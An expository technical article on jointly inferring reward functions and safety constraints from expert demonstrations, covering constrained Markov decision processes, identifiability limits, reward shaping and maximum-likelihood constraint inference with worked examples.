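# Learning Rewards and Safety Constraints Together from the Same Demonstrations

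## Objectives, limits and what demonstrations show

Learning from demonstration is a way to program a robot or other automated agent without writing its instructions by hand. An expert performs the task, and an algorithm infers from a recording why the expert behaved that way. The reason may be an objective or a limit. For example, a delivery driver takes one street because it is quicker and avoids another because the law bars lorries from it. An algorithm given only the route must work out which choices reflect an objective and which reflect a limit. A small literature in robotics and machine learning tries to recover both together from the same recordings.

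Limits are often harder to write down than objectives. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a highway. A short gap between cars is acceptable in good weather and slow, dense traffic, but the gap has to be longer in bad weather and fast, sparse traffic. Drivers adjust the gap constantly without stating a formula, so recordings of their driving seem a better source for the rule than an engineer's guess.

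### Rewards, constraints and penalties

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions from an expert doing a task. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and speed, and an action is what the expert does next. Any sequence of states and actions, whoever produced it, is a *trajectory*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions that sets the probability of each action in each state.

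A *reward function* scores states and actions by how well the task is going. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that searches, usually by trial and error, for the policy with the highest total reward. Control engineers tend to minimise the negative of the reward, called the *task cost*.

A *constraint* is a limit on behaviour that applies no matter how much reward an agent could gain by breaking it. A *hard constraint* forbids certain states or actions. A *soft constraint* limits the expected total of some quantity over an episode (one run of the task), so individual episodes may exceed the limit. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) explain the difference in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* with a rule against using more than 3 units of energy. The rule applies to every episode if it is a hard constraint, but only to the average across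 episodes if it is soft. An agent that uses 2 units in half its episodes and 4 in the other half therefore satisfies the soft constraint but violates the hard one.

The quantity that a constraint limits, energy in this case, is called the *constraint cost*. An agent tries to minimize its task cost, but it only has to keep its constraint cost under the bound.

A *penalty* is a finite loss of reward for a behaviour, so an agent will still choose that behaviour if it gains enough reward elsewhere. A soft constraint also tolerates an occasional breach, but it sets a fixed limit on the average amount of the behaviour, and no amount of reward justifies exceeding that limit.

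Constraints can come from laws or from physical limits, and both appear in demonstrations as states and actions that never occur. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start from a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit, and never accelerates harder than 4 m/s² because its engine can't.

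The standard mathematical model for all this is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function and a set of probabilities for where each action leads, where those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds one or more limits on constraint costs. With a single limit, the agent's problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon .$$

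Here $r$ is the reward, $c$ the constraint cost, $\epsilon$ the bound, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ the average over the episodes that policy $\pi$ generates. In words: maximise the expected total reward, subject to a bound on the expected total constraint cost. (Many papers also multiply the terms at step $t$ by a discount $\gamma^t$, so that later steps count for less.)

The same formula can express hard constraints, with $c=1$ on every forbidden state, $c=0$ everywhere else, and $\epsilon=0$. Since $c$ is never negative, its average total can be zero only if every episode that could happen has a total of zero, which means the agent never enters a forbidden state. Liu and colleagues call a constraint hard when the bound equals the lowest constraint cost that any trajectory can have, usually zero, and soft when the bound is higher.

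This model is already widely used outside the inverse problem. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for research on agents that must avoid dangerous mistakes while they are still learning. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) call the constrained approach prevalent but complain that researchers represent constraints in many ways and seldom examine how these relate. So when a paper reports that an algorithm recovered "the constraint", it helps to check whether that means a set of forbidden states or a bound on an average.

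### Three inverse problems

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, and perhaps a constraint, and finds a policy. In the inverse problems, the learner observes the behaviour of someone who has already solved such a problem, more or less well, and tries to infer what that problem was. The inverse problems differ in what the learner receives besides the demonstrations.

In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the learner infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations, usually assuming that the expert faced no constraints beyond those of the environment. Scobee and Sastry trace the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 asked which function a given control law optimises, and to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who brought the question to Markov decision processes in 2000. A well-known weakness of IRL is that many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, even when the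 expert faced no extra constraints. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Practical methods add a further principle to choose one of the rewards that fit.

In *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL, or inverse constraint learning in some papers), the learner usually receives the reward and infers the constraints. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives perhaps the plainest version of the reasoning. It assumes that the task cost and the robot's dynamics are known and that the expert is close to optimal. If the expert did not take a trajectory that reaches the goal at clearly lower cost, that trajectory must violate an unknown constraint. The algorithm samples such lower-cost trajectories, labels them unsafe, and looks for a set of unsafe regions that touches all of them and none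 of the demonstrations.

In *joint learning*, the learner infers both the reward and the constraints. Liu and colleagues call this "relatively unexplored" and warn that IRL and ICRL are each already ambiguous, so doing both at once can make the ambiguity substantially worse.

Two similar set-ups are easily mistaken for joint learning, but each infers only the reward or only the constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that knows the constraints and infers the reward. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, study a learner that infers the constraints several experts share, without knowing the experts' rewards or trying to recover them.

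### Why most work fixes the reward

Gaurav and colleagues supply the reward instead of learning it because it is hard to tell whether an expert's behaviour obeys a constraint, maximises a reward, or does both. They therefore assume the reward "for simplicity" and learn a single constraint. Chou and colleagues gave much the same reason four years earlier. They observed that once a constraint looks like a penalty, nobody can tell whether a motion avoided the penalty or lowered the true task cost, and that a known task cost avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues describe the issue as one of identifiability. A reward or constraint is *identifiable* if the data determine it uniquely, up to changes that don't affect behaviour, and ICRL methods assume an observable reward in the hope of getting closer to identifiability.

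Scobee and Sastry suggest two sources for the known reward. The reward can be generic, such as reaching the goal in the least time, or the learner can obtain it from an earlier, unobstructed version of the same situation. For the second option, they first recorded people walking through an empty space and used IRL to learn a reward from those walks. They then looked for the obstacle that would explain how people walked later. This option is attractive, but it needs a period in which the experimenter is sure that the constraint was absent.

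The assumption of a known reward is still in use. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines the constraint problem with a known reward, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) lists access to the task reward as a requirement of ICRL. Lindner and colleagues call this assumption often unrealistic. In driving, for example, people on the same road have different destinations and tastes, and the learner isn't given each driver's reward.

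Fixing the reward also determines which behaviour the constraint has to account for. If the engineer's reward leaves out something the expert cared about, the learner can only use a constraint to explain the behaviour that the reward does not.

### The marked zone

A robot has to reach a charging point on the far side of a marked zone. Crossing the zone gives a task reward of −4 and going around it gives −6, yet the robot goes around. An observer who knows both rewards can see that they don't fully explain the robot's choice, because it took the route with the lower reward.

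The zone may be off limits, or crossing it may carry a penalty of 3, which raises the cost of crossing to 7 and makes the alternative, at 6, the better choice. Both explanations fit the recording perfectly, as does any other penalty above 2. We can compare the two explanations by building one robot on each and changing the floor plan.

| Floor plan | Robot with the prohibition | Robot with the penalty of 3 |
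|---|---|---|
| Going round costs 6, as demonstrated | goes round | goes round (6 against 7) |
| Going round costs 10 | goes round | crosses (7 against 10) |
| No way round | stops | crosses, at a cost of 7 |

The last row assumes that reaching the charging point is worth more than 7, since otherwise both robots would stay where they are. With a bigger penalty, the robots still behave differently, but only when the detour is longer. If the penalty is 20, crossing reduces the total reward by 24, so the robot with the penalty keeps going round until the detour would reduce it by more. Whether a big enough penalty works as well as a prohibition in practice is a separate question.

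Liu and colleagues give a similar example with rewards, in which a very small change of task leads the agent into a state the expert avoided. The shortest path earns 10 and passes through that state. The next-shortest path avoids it and earns 9, and the expert always takes this path. A penalty of $1+\eta$ on the state explains the expert's choice for any positive $\eta$, but if $\eta$ is tiny, the penalty leaves almost no margin. If the reward of the longer path falls from 9 to $9-2\eta$, the shortest path earns more even after the penalty, $10-(1+\eta)=9-\eta$, so the agent takes it and enters the state.

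A demonstration can also fail to reveal a prohibition. In the recorded trip, the prohibition on entering the zone, if there is one, is an *active constraint*, meaning that removing it would change the route. If the cost of going round had been only 3, the robot would have gone round with or without a rule, and the recording would contain no evidence of one.

All this assumes that the observer knows the 4 and the 6, which is not the case in joint learning. The robot may then have gone round because its wheels run better on the floor there, which made it the easier route without any rule or penalty.

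### Why people want two separate objects

Even when a single reward with penalties can reproduce the demonstrations, the usual reason for separating the reward from the constraints is *transfer*, the use of a learned reward or constraint in a task or environment other than the one demonstrated. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a learner that watches some drivers turn left and others turn right, and must then drive straight on. The demonstrated destinations no longer matter, but the learner must still keep a proper distance, stay in its lane and avoid crashing. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) gave the learner the reward and had it infer only the constraints. They report that these constraints transferred to agents with different bodies or different rewards.

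Keeping the rule separate from the reward also helps when the robot moves to a warehouse that has no rule about the zone, because the learner can delete the rule. If the learner has folded the rule into the reward, the robot will keep making the detour, and its owner may not know which part of the reward to change.

A separate rule is also attractive because people can read and check it. Chou and colleagues argue that constraints are sometimes easier to interpret than a cost function, and that a car "must avoid collision, not simply give collisions a cost penalty". Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, add that a single reward that must match every detail of an expert's behaviour tends to become complicated and brittle, when a simple reward and a few clear prohibitions would do. These arguments are most convincing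 when the constraint is a list of forbidden places. Gaurav and colleagues represent their constraint with a neural network, which an inspector can query state by state but cannot read as a written rule.

The learner gets these benefits only if it separates rewards from constraints correctly. *Confounding* means attributing to the reward behavior that a constraint caused, or the reverse. If the learner mistakes a preference for a prohibition, its robot refuses to do things that the expert would have done for a good enough reason. For example, it stops at the marked zone when there is no way round, even though the expert's penalty for crossing is only 7. If it mistakes a prohibition for a preference, the robot treats crossing a forbidden zone as a finite penalty and crosses once the detour's penalty is larger.

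Shah and colleagues show how easily false prohibitions arise. They gave a joint learner 20 trajectories through a small grid, 10 from an expert that favoured grass and 10 from one that favoured rocks, along with the terrain type of every cell. The learner had to infer both experts' preferences and the cells that neither could enter. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several permitted cells as forbidden because neither expert had visited them.

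Both kinds of mistake may not show up in the task that produced the data. The robot with the prohibition and the robot with the penalty always take the same route across the original floor, so both will pass a test that only repeats the demonstrated task.

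## Why many pairs of reward and constraint fit the same behaviour

A rule against entering the marked zone and a large enough penalty for crossing it lead to the same route. This ambiguity does not depend on the floor plan. Part of it exists even without constraints, when the learner only has to infer a reward.

### Rewards that differ without changing behaviour

*Potential shaping* changes a reward without changing which behaviour is best. Choose any number $\eta(s)$ for each state, called the state's potential, and replace the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ with

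$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \eta(s) - \gamma\,\eta(s') .$$

The agent gains $\eta(s)$ when it leaves a state and loses $\gamma\,\eta(s')$ when it arrives in the next one. After discounting, the loss on arriving in a state cancels the gain on leaving it, so over a whole trajectory only the potential of the starting state remains. The returns of all trajectories from the same start therefore change by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999.

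Suppose a robot has to get from a dock to a charger, on a trip short enough to set $\gamma=1$. The corridor route earns −1 for the first door and −3 for the stretch behind it, a total of −4. The hall route earns −5, so the robot takes the corridor. Suppose we then give the corridor a potential of 5 and every other place a potential of 0. Shaping subtracts 5 from the reward for the door and adds 5 to the reward for the stretch behind it, making them −6 and +2. The total is still −4, so the robot still takes the corridor. Someone reading the shaped reward could conclude that the expert strongly disliked entering the corridor, but the drop from −1 to −6 comes only from the choice of potential.

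How much a learner can infer also depends on its model of the expert. If the expert always takes the best action, the demonstrations show which action is best in each state but not by how much. Much of the theory therefore uses a *maximum-entropy model*, in which the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analyse a version that also works when actions have random results. Their expert maximises its total reward plus $\beta$ times the entropy of its choices, where entropy measures how evenly the expert spreads its choices over the actions. The number $\beta$ is the *temperature*, and a higher temperature means more random behaviour. The resulting policy is

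$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ there and acting optimally afterwards. Such an expert takes every action now and then, and its mistakes are informative. At temperature 1, if it takes one action three times as often as another, the first is worth $\ln 3\approx 1.10$ more.

The frequencies reveal differences between actions in the same state, but not $V$ itself. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function $v$ at all, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its value function:

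$$r(s,a) = \beta\ln\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') .$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. The last two terms are potential shaping with $v$ as the potential, averaged over the possible next states. So a maximum-entropy expert's policy determines the reward only up to shaping. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 36 states and 4 actions, the reward has 144 numbers. The policy supplies 108 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so 36 of the reward's unknowns stay free.

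Economists found this result earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 as well as to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it beyond finite sets of states and actions, and adds that the reward can take any value where the expert never goes. All of this work assumes known dynamics and no safety constraint, which leaves the reward as the only unknown.

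This ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose asking whether all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. Rewards that differ only by shaping lead to the same result when used to plan in the environment of the demonstrations, but can lead to different results when the environment changes.

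### What an active constraint adds

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour asked whether the reward can still be identified up to shaping when the expert also obeys constraints. Their learner receives the dynamics, the constraint costs and the bounds, and infers only the reward.

They describe behaviour by its *occupancy measure* $\mu$, which lists the discounted share of time that the expert spends on each pair of state and action. The expected reward is then a weighted sum, $r^{\top}\mu$, and the expert solves

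$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal F}\; r^{\top}\mu - f(\mu).$$

The function $f$ represents the expert's preference for randomness. For a maximum-entropy expert, $f$ is $-\beta$ times the entropy of the expert's choices. The *feasible set* $\mathcal F$ contains every occupancy measure that the dynamics allow and that satisfies all the limits $c_i^{\top}\mu\le\epsilon_i$. It is a flat-sided solid, and each limit may cut off a piece of it.

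The rewards that fit depend on where the expert sits in this solid, and the tool for describing that is the *normal cone*:

$$N_{\mathcal F}(\mu)=\{\,h : h^{\top}(\tilde\mu-\mu)\le 0 \ \text{ for all } \tilde\mu\in\mathcal F\,\}.$$

A direction $h$ belongs to the cone if no feasible move away from $\mu$ makes progress along $h$. For example, suppose a person can move only by walking on the floor of a room. In the middle of the room, only straight up and straight down belong to the cone, because walking never changes the person's height. Against a wall, the direction into the wall also belongs, alone or combined with any amount of up or down. In a corner, the directions into both walls belong, along with every direction between them.

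Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that $\mu$ is optimal for a reward $r$ exactly when

$$r\in\partial f(\mu)+N_{\mathcal F}(\mu),\qquad N_{\mathcal F}(\mu)=\mathcal U+\operatorname{cone}\{c_i : i \text{ active}\}+\operatorname{cone}\{-e_{s,a} : \mu(s,a)=0\}.$$

The term $\partial f(\mu)$ is the slope of $f$ at the expert's behaviour, which for a maximum-entropy expert is $\beta\ln\pi$ up to shaping. The set $\mathcal U$ contains all the shaping terms. The next term lets the learner add any non-negative multiple of an active constraint's cost to the reward. The expert already does as much of the limited behaviour as the limit permits, so a higher reward for it would not change the expert's behaviour. The last term lets the learner lower the reward of anything the expert never does.

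The theorem requires that some behaviour stay strictly within every limit (Slater's condition), that $f$ be convex, and that there be finitely many states and actions. To use it for inference, the expert must also be exactly optimal for some reward, and the learner must know the expert's $\mu$ exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that real demonstrations are only approximately optimal.

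The last term vanishes for a maximum-entropy expert, because such an expert sometimes takes every action, but it doesn't vanish for every kind of expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-action example with no constraint, in which a different $f$, half the squared length of $\mu$, makes the expert choose action 2 every time. Any reward gap of 1 or more in favour of action 2 then fits, so the demonstrations look the same whether action 1 is slightly worse or ruinous.

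### Two actions and a limit of three quarters

Their smallest example with a constraint has one state and two actions. The expert may use action 2 at most 3/4 of the time. Action 1 has reward 0, action 2 has reward 2, and the temperature is 1.

Without the limit the expert would choose action 2 with probability $e^2/(1+e^2)\approx 0.88$. The limit stops it at 0.75. To see which other rewards give 0.75, write $\Delta$ for the reward gap between the actions and $p$ for the share of action 2. The expert maximises $\Delta p$ plus the entropy of its choice, and the slope of that sum is

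$$\Delta-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $p=3/4$ the slope is $\Delta-\ln 3$. If it is positive, the expert would use action 2 more often without the limit. If it is zero, the expert would choose 3/4 even without the limit. If it is negative, the expert chooses a probability below 3/4. The observed behaviour therefore fits every gap of at least $\ln 3\approx 1.10$, including the true gap of 2 and a gap of 200.

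A learner that overlooks the limit infers a single gap of $\ln 3$, which is too small. The true gap is larger by $2-\ln 3\approx 0.90$. This difference is the *multiplier*, which measures how strongly the active constraint counteracts the reward. Knowing the limit makes the learner's answer less precise but correct, because the set of gaps that fit the behaviour now includes the true one.

### When the limit is unknown too

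In joint learning, the learner sees an expert who uses action 2 three quarters of the time and has to infer both the gap and the limit. By the same calculation, two families of pairs fit. In one, the gap is exactly $\ln 3$ and the limit is anything from 3/4 upwards, including no limit at all. In the other, the limit is exactly 3/4 and the gap is anything from $\ln 3$ upwards. Treating such a round share as a sign of a rule relies on a belief about how people write rules, which no amount of recorded behaviour can confirm.

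The table compares three of these pairs to show how much the predicted share of action 2 depends on the choice of pair when something changes.

| Explanation | As demonstrated | Limit lifted | Action 2 earns 1 less | Action 2 earns 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of ln 3, no limit | 75% | 75% | 52% | 89% |
| Gap of 2, limit of 3/4 | 75% | 88% | 73% | 75% |
| Gap of 5, limit of 3/4 | 75% | 99% | 75% | 75% |

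If the second row is true but the learner selects the first, it treats a limit as a weaker preference, and its agent will exceed the limit as soon as action 2 becomes more rewarding.

The same ambiguity arises with more states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when $f$ is strictly convex and the limits leave some slack, a constrained expert with reward $r$ behaves like an unconstrained expert with reward $r-\sum_i\xi_i c_i$, where $\xi_i$ is the multiplier of constraint $i$. Any behaviour explained by a reward and a soft constraint can therefore also be explained by a reward alone. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same point informally.

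Even when the reward is known, several constraints can fit the same demonstrations, so ICRL methods need a rule for choosing among them. Liu and colleagues describe the usual rule as looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. This makes sense when the reward is fixed, because the reward alone leaves some behaviour unexplained. But if the learner may choose any reward, it can always absorb a soft constraint into the reward, and the smallest set is then empty. A joint learner that reports a soft constraint must therefore rely on something other than this rule, such as a restriction on which rewards it may consider.

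With unlimited demonstrations, we could in principle distinguish a hard constraint from a finite penalty, because a maximum-entropy expert without constraints takes every action with some positive probability. But few datasets are large enough to show the difference when the penalty is large. For example, a penalty of 10 at temperature 1, applied to one of two otherwise equal actions, makes the expert choose that action about once in 22,000 decisions.

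What a learner can infer also depends on how it models the expert. Take the limit of 3/4 again, with an expert who has no preference for randomness and receives a reward of 1 for action 2. The expert mixes the actions three to one because the limit forces it to. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour observe that the equivalent unconstrained reward is zero for both actions, which makes every mixture optimal, including those that break the limit. A steady three-to-one mixture from this expert is therefore evidence of a limit, since the only other explanation is complete indifference. A learner that assumes a maximum-entropy expert would attribute the same mixture to ordinary noise.

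### Limits that leave no trace

Only active constraints appear in the theorem. Suppose the gap is $\ln 3$ and the limit is 9/10. The expert stops at 3/4, so the limit is inactive, and the expert would do the same under a limit of 8/10 or no limit at all. The learner can rule out limits below 3/4, because the expert would have broken them, but it can't tell whether there is a limit above 3/4 or what it is.

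Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour count a constraint as active when the expert meets it with equality, but in one borderline case an active constraint has no effect on behaviour. When the gap is exactly $\ln 3$ and the limit is exactly 3/4, the expert would meet the limit exactly even without the constraint.

Inverse optimisation, which infers the objective behind an observed decision, has the same limitation. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) characterises an optimal decision $z$ by the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that balance the slope of the objective against the constraints. Each constraint $g_i(z)\le 0$ enters with a multiplier $\lambda_i$, and one of the conditions is $\lambda_i\,g_i(z)=0$. If the decision is strictly within the limit set by a constraint, $g_i(z)$ is not zero, so $\lambda_i$ must be zero and the constraint drops out of the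 balance.

Experts tend to avoid the most dangerous situations, so their demonstrations can leave out the evidence that matters most for safety. For example, a driver whose road to work runs inland provides no evidence about where the cliff edge is. One answer is to ask for demonstrations that go right up to the limit. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) does this by choosing new start and goal positions for the expert that should reduce the algorithm's uncertainty about the constraint.

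Locating a whole constraint this way could take many experts. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) considers experts who share one constraint and optimise different rewards. The constraint cost has one unknown number for each pair of state and action, and determining a flat surface in $d$ dimensions takes $d$ independent points. The paper therefore requires as many linearly independent expert policies as there are such pairs, which is 144 in a grid of 36 cells with 4 actions. According to the paper, this condition is strong, but a learner can often manage with less if new rewards will only lead it into part of the environment.

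Even then the constraint cost isn't fully unique, because shaping applies to costs too. Adding $\eta(s)-\gamma\,\eta(s')$ to a constraint cost shifts every policy's expected total by the same amount. If the bound shifts by that amount too, the constraint allows the same policies. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the dynamics stay the same.

### What more demonstrations cannot settle

More recordings of the same expert in the same setting only improve the estimate of $\mu$. They cannot remove the ambiguity due to reward shaping, show how far the reward gap exceeds what an active limit requires, locate an inactive limit, or distinguish a soft limit from a penalty that produces the same behaviour.

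The sample-size guarantee that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive is accordingly a guarantee about behaviour. For features of size $R$ or less, $d$ reward weights and a failure probability $\delta$, the learner needs

$$N=\left\lceil \frac{32R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

sufficiently long trajectories to come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's score. With $R=1$, $d=36$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ that is about 23,000. (The bound is a worst case and may be far too pessimistic.) Those trajectories secure an agent that scores almost as well as the expert under the demonstrated conditions. They do not secure the expert's reward.

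*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) shows the same limit for controllers that repeatedly plan a short way ahead with a quadratic cost. The learner infers only the objective, not constraints. To recover $p$ unknown cost parameters from $K$ observed actions, with $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs, it needs both $p\le Km$ and $p\le m(n+1)$. The second condition doesn't depend on $K$, so with one state variable and one input, a cost with three parameters stays ambiguous however many actions the learner observes.

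### Using the reward under new dynamics or limits

The remaining ambiguity can cause mistakes when the learner uses the reward elsewhere, because the shaping was neutral only under the dynamics for which it was computed. In the dock example, suppose a builder moves the charger to just behind the corridor door. The true reward is now −1 for the trip through the corridor and −5 for the trip through the hall. A learner that had settled on the shaped reward still subtracts 6 for the corridor door, but no longer adds the +2 that used to make up for it, so its robot takes the hall.

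Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that a learned reward generalises if all the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to the same optimal behaviour under the new conditions. They prove that, for a maximum-entropy expert, a learned reward generalises to every combination of constraint bounds and small changes in the dynamics if and only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to an added constant. Demonstrations never determine the reward this precisely if the environment has more than one state and the learner may consider any reward.

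Considering fewer possible rewards can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the reward must be a weighted sum of known features. If no combination of those features can reproduce the effect of reward shaping or a constraint cost, the demonstrations determine the reward exactly. A rank calculation can check this condition, but it requires already knowing the dynamics and the constraint costs.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in a simulated grid of 36 cells. Two limits allowed the expert very little time in two rectangles of cells. The small class of rewards had features only for the 20 boundary cells, one per cell, and passed the rank check. The large class had a feature for every cell and failed it. The learners received the expert's exact occupancy measure, and half of them also received the limits. The table shows how far each learned reward fell short of the expert's score, first with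 the limits in force and then with the limits lifted.

| What the learner knew | Limits in force | Limits lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Limits known, small class | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
| Limits known, large class | under 0.000001 | 0.0017 |
| Limits ignored, small class | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Limits ignored, large class | 0.010 | 0.59 |

Among the learners that ignored the limits, the one with the large reward class did better in the demonstrated setting but worse after the limits were lifted. Its learned reward included the limits, so its agent still acted as if they applied. These results come from one small grid without sampling noise, and the two best learners were given the limits, which a joint learner has to infer.

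Varying the conditions of the demonstrations also helps. Cao and colleagues show that a reward can be identified up to a constant when the same reward is demonstrated under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives guarantees for finite data. Two experts with sufficiently different dynamics are enough for the reward to transfer to any dynamics, and one expert is enough if the dynamics change only slightly. The guarantee for one expert is consistent with the theorem of 2023 because it concerns how much reward the transferred policy loses, while the theorem requires identical optimal behaviour. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics for the expert's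 next demonstration, and report that it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. In all three studies, only the reward is unknown and there are no safety constraints.

### Theory for the joint problem

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no theorem that says when demonstrations identify both an unknown reward and an unknown constraint. The recent results each hold either the reward or the constraint fixed, or leave one of them out. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) recovers unknown constraints from the KKT conditions. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement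 Learning* (2024) describes the whole set of constraint costs under which the expert would be optimal, rather than choosing one.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann that give some reason for pessimism about joint learning. The theorems concern a learner that infers both the reward and the expert's way of making decisions from a single stream of data. If the learner favours explanations that are simple overall, some degenerate solutions always remain. A constraint is arguably part of how an expert turns a reward into behaviour, so learning rewards and constraints together looks like a special case of this problem. But the case is much narrower, because the learner still knows that the expert optimises, and nobody seems to have worked out whether the theorems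 apply to it. Skalse and Abate leave environments with constraints to future work.

A joint learner may also not need to identify the reward and constraint fully. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026), which infers objectives from observed decisions, points out that many objectives can fit a decision and still give the same value for the quantity that matters in the new setting. Similarly, a robot could choose an action without knowing which pair is correct if all the pairs that fit the demonstrations lead to the same action in the new task. In the two-action example, they do so as long as nothing changes, but lead to different actions as soon as the reward for action 2 goes up.

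## Dividing behaviour by likelihood

Many pairs of reward and constraint can fit the same demonstrations, so a learner needs a rule for choosing one. A popular rule, maximum likelihood, is to choose the explanation that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. In 2019 Scobee and Sastry used this rule to infer constraints when the reward is already known. The learner can then compare the demonstrations with what the known reward predicts the expert would have done without the constraint. A learner that must also infer the reward has no fixed prediction to compare them with, and can barely distinguish a prohibition from a penalty by likelihood alone.

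### Removing forbidden trajectories from the sum

In the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ is proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$. To get an actual probability, we divide by the sum of $e^{R}$ over all possible trajectories, called the *normalising sum*. A hard constraint that forbids a set of trajectories $F$ removes them from this sum:

$$P(\xi\mid F)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(F)}\ \text{ if } \xi\notin F,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},\qquad Z(F)=\sum_{\xi\notin F}e^{R(\xi)} .$$

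Removing trajectories makes $Z$ smaller, so every remaining trajectory becomes more probable. For $N$ independent demonstrations that all obey the constraint, the log-likelihood is

$$\ln P(\text{demonstrations}\mid F)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(\xi_j)-N\ln Z(F).$$

When the reward is known, the first term is the same for every constraint, so the best constraint is the one that makes $Z$ as small as possible without forbidding anything the expert did. This constraint raises the log-likelihood by $-N\ln(1-q)$ compared with no constraint, where $q$ is the probability that an unconstrained expert would have taken a forbidden trajectory. The increase is close to zero if the constraint forbids only trajectories that an unconstrained expert would almost never have taken.

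Suppose a robot can reach its charger by three paths of equal reward, and ten demonstrations use only paths B and C. Without a constraint, each path has probability 1/3. Forbidding path A raises the probability of each of the other two to 1/2, so the log-likelihood of the demonstrations rises by $10\ln(3/2)\approx 4.05$. If path A's reward were so low that the expert would take it only once in a hundred trips even without a constraint, forbidding it would add only 0.10.

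### Adding constraints one at a time

A learner that may forbid any set of states and actions will forbid everything it hasn't seen, because that makes $Z$ smallest. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only small candidates, each of which forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature (a property such as the colour of a cell). Their algorithm then builds up a set of constraints:

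1. Fix the reward and start with no added constraints.
2. Compute how a maximum-entropy expert would behave under the constraints found so far.
3. For each candidate, compute the share of that expert's trajectories that would break it at least once. Discard any candidate that a demonstration breaks.
4. Pick the candidate with the largest share, which is also the one that adds the most likelihood.
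5. If it improves the fit by more than a threshold, add it and return to step 2. Otherwise stop without adding it.

Picking the best candidate each time doesn't always produce the best combination, but with two constraints the algorithm rules out at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would rule out. With any number of constraints, it rules out at least 63% of what the best set of the same size would.

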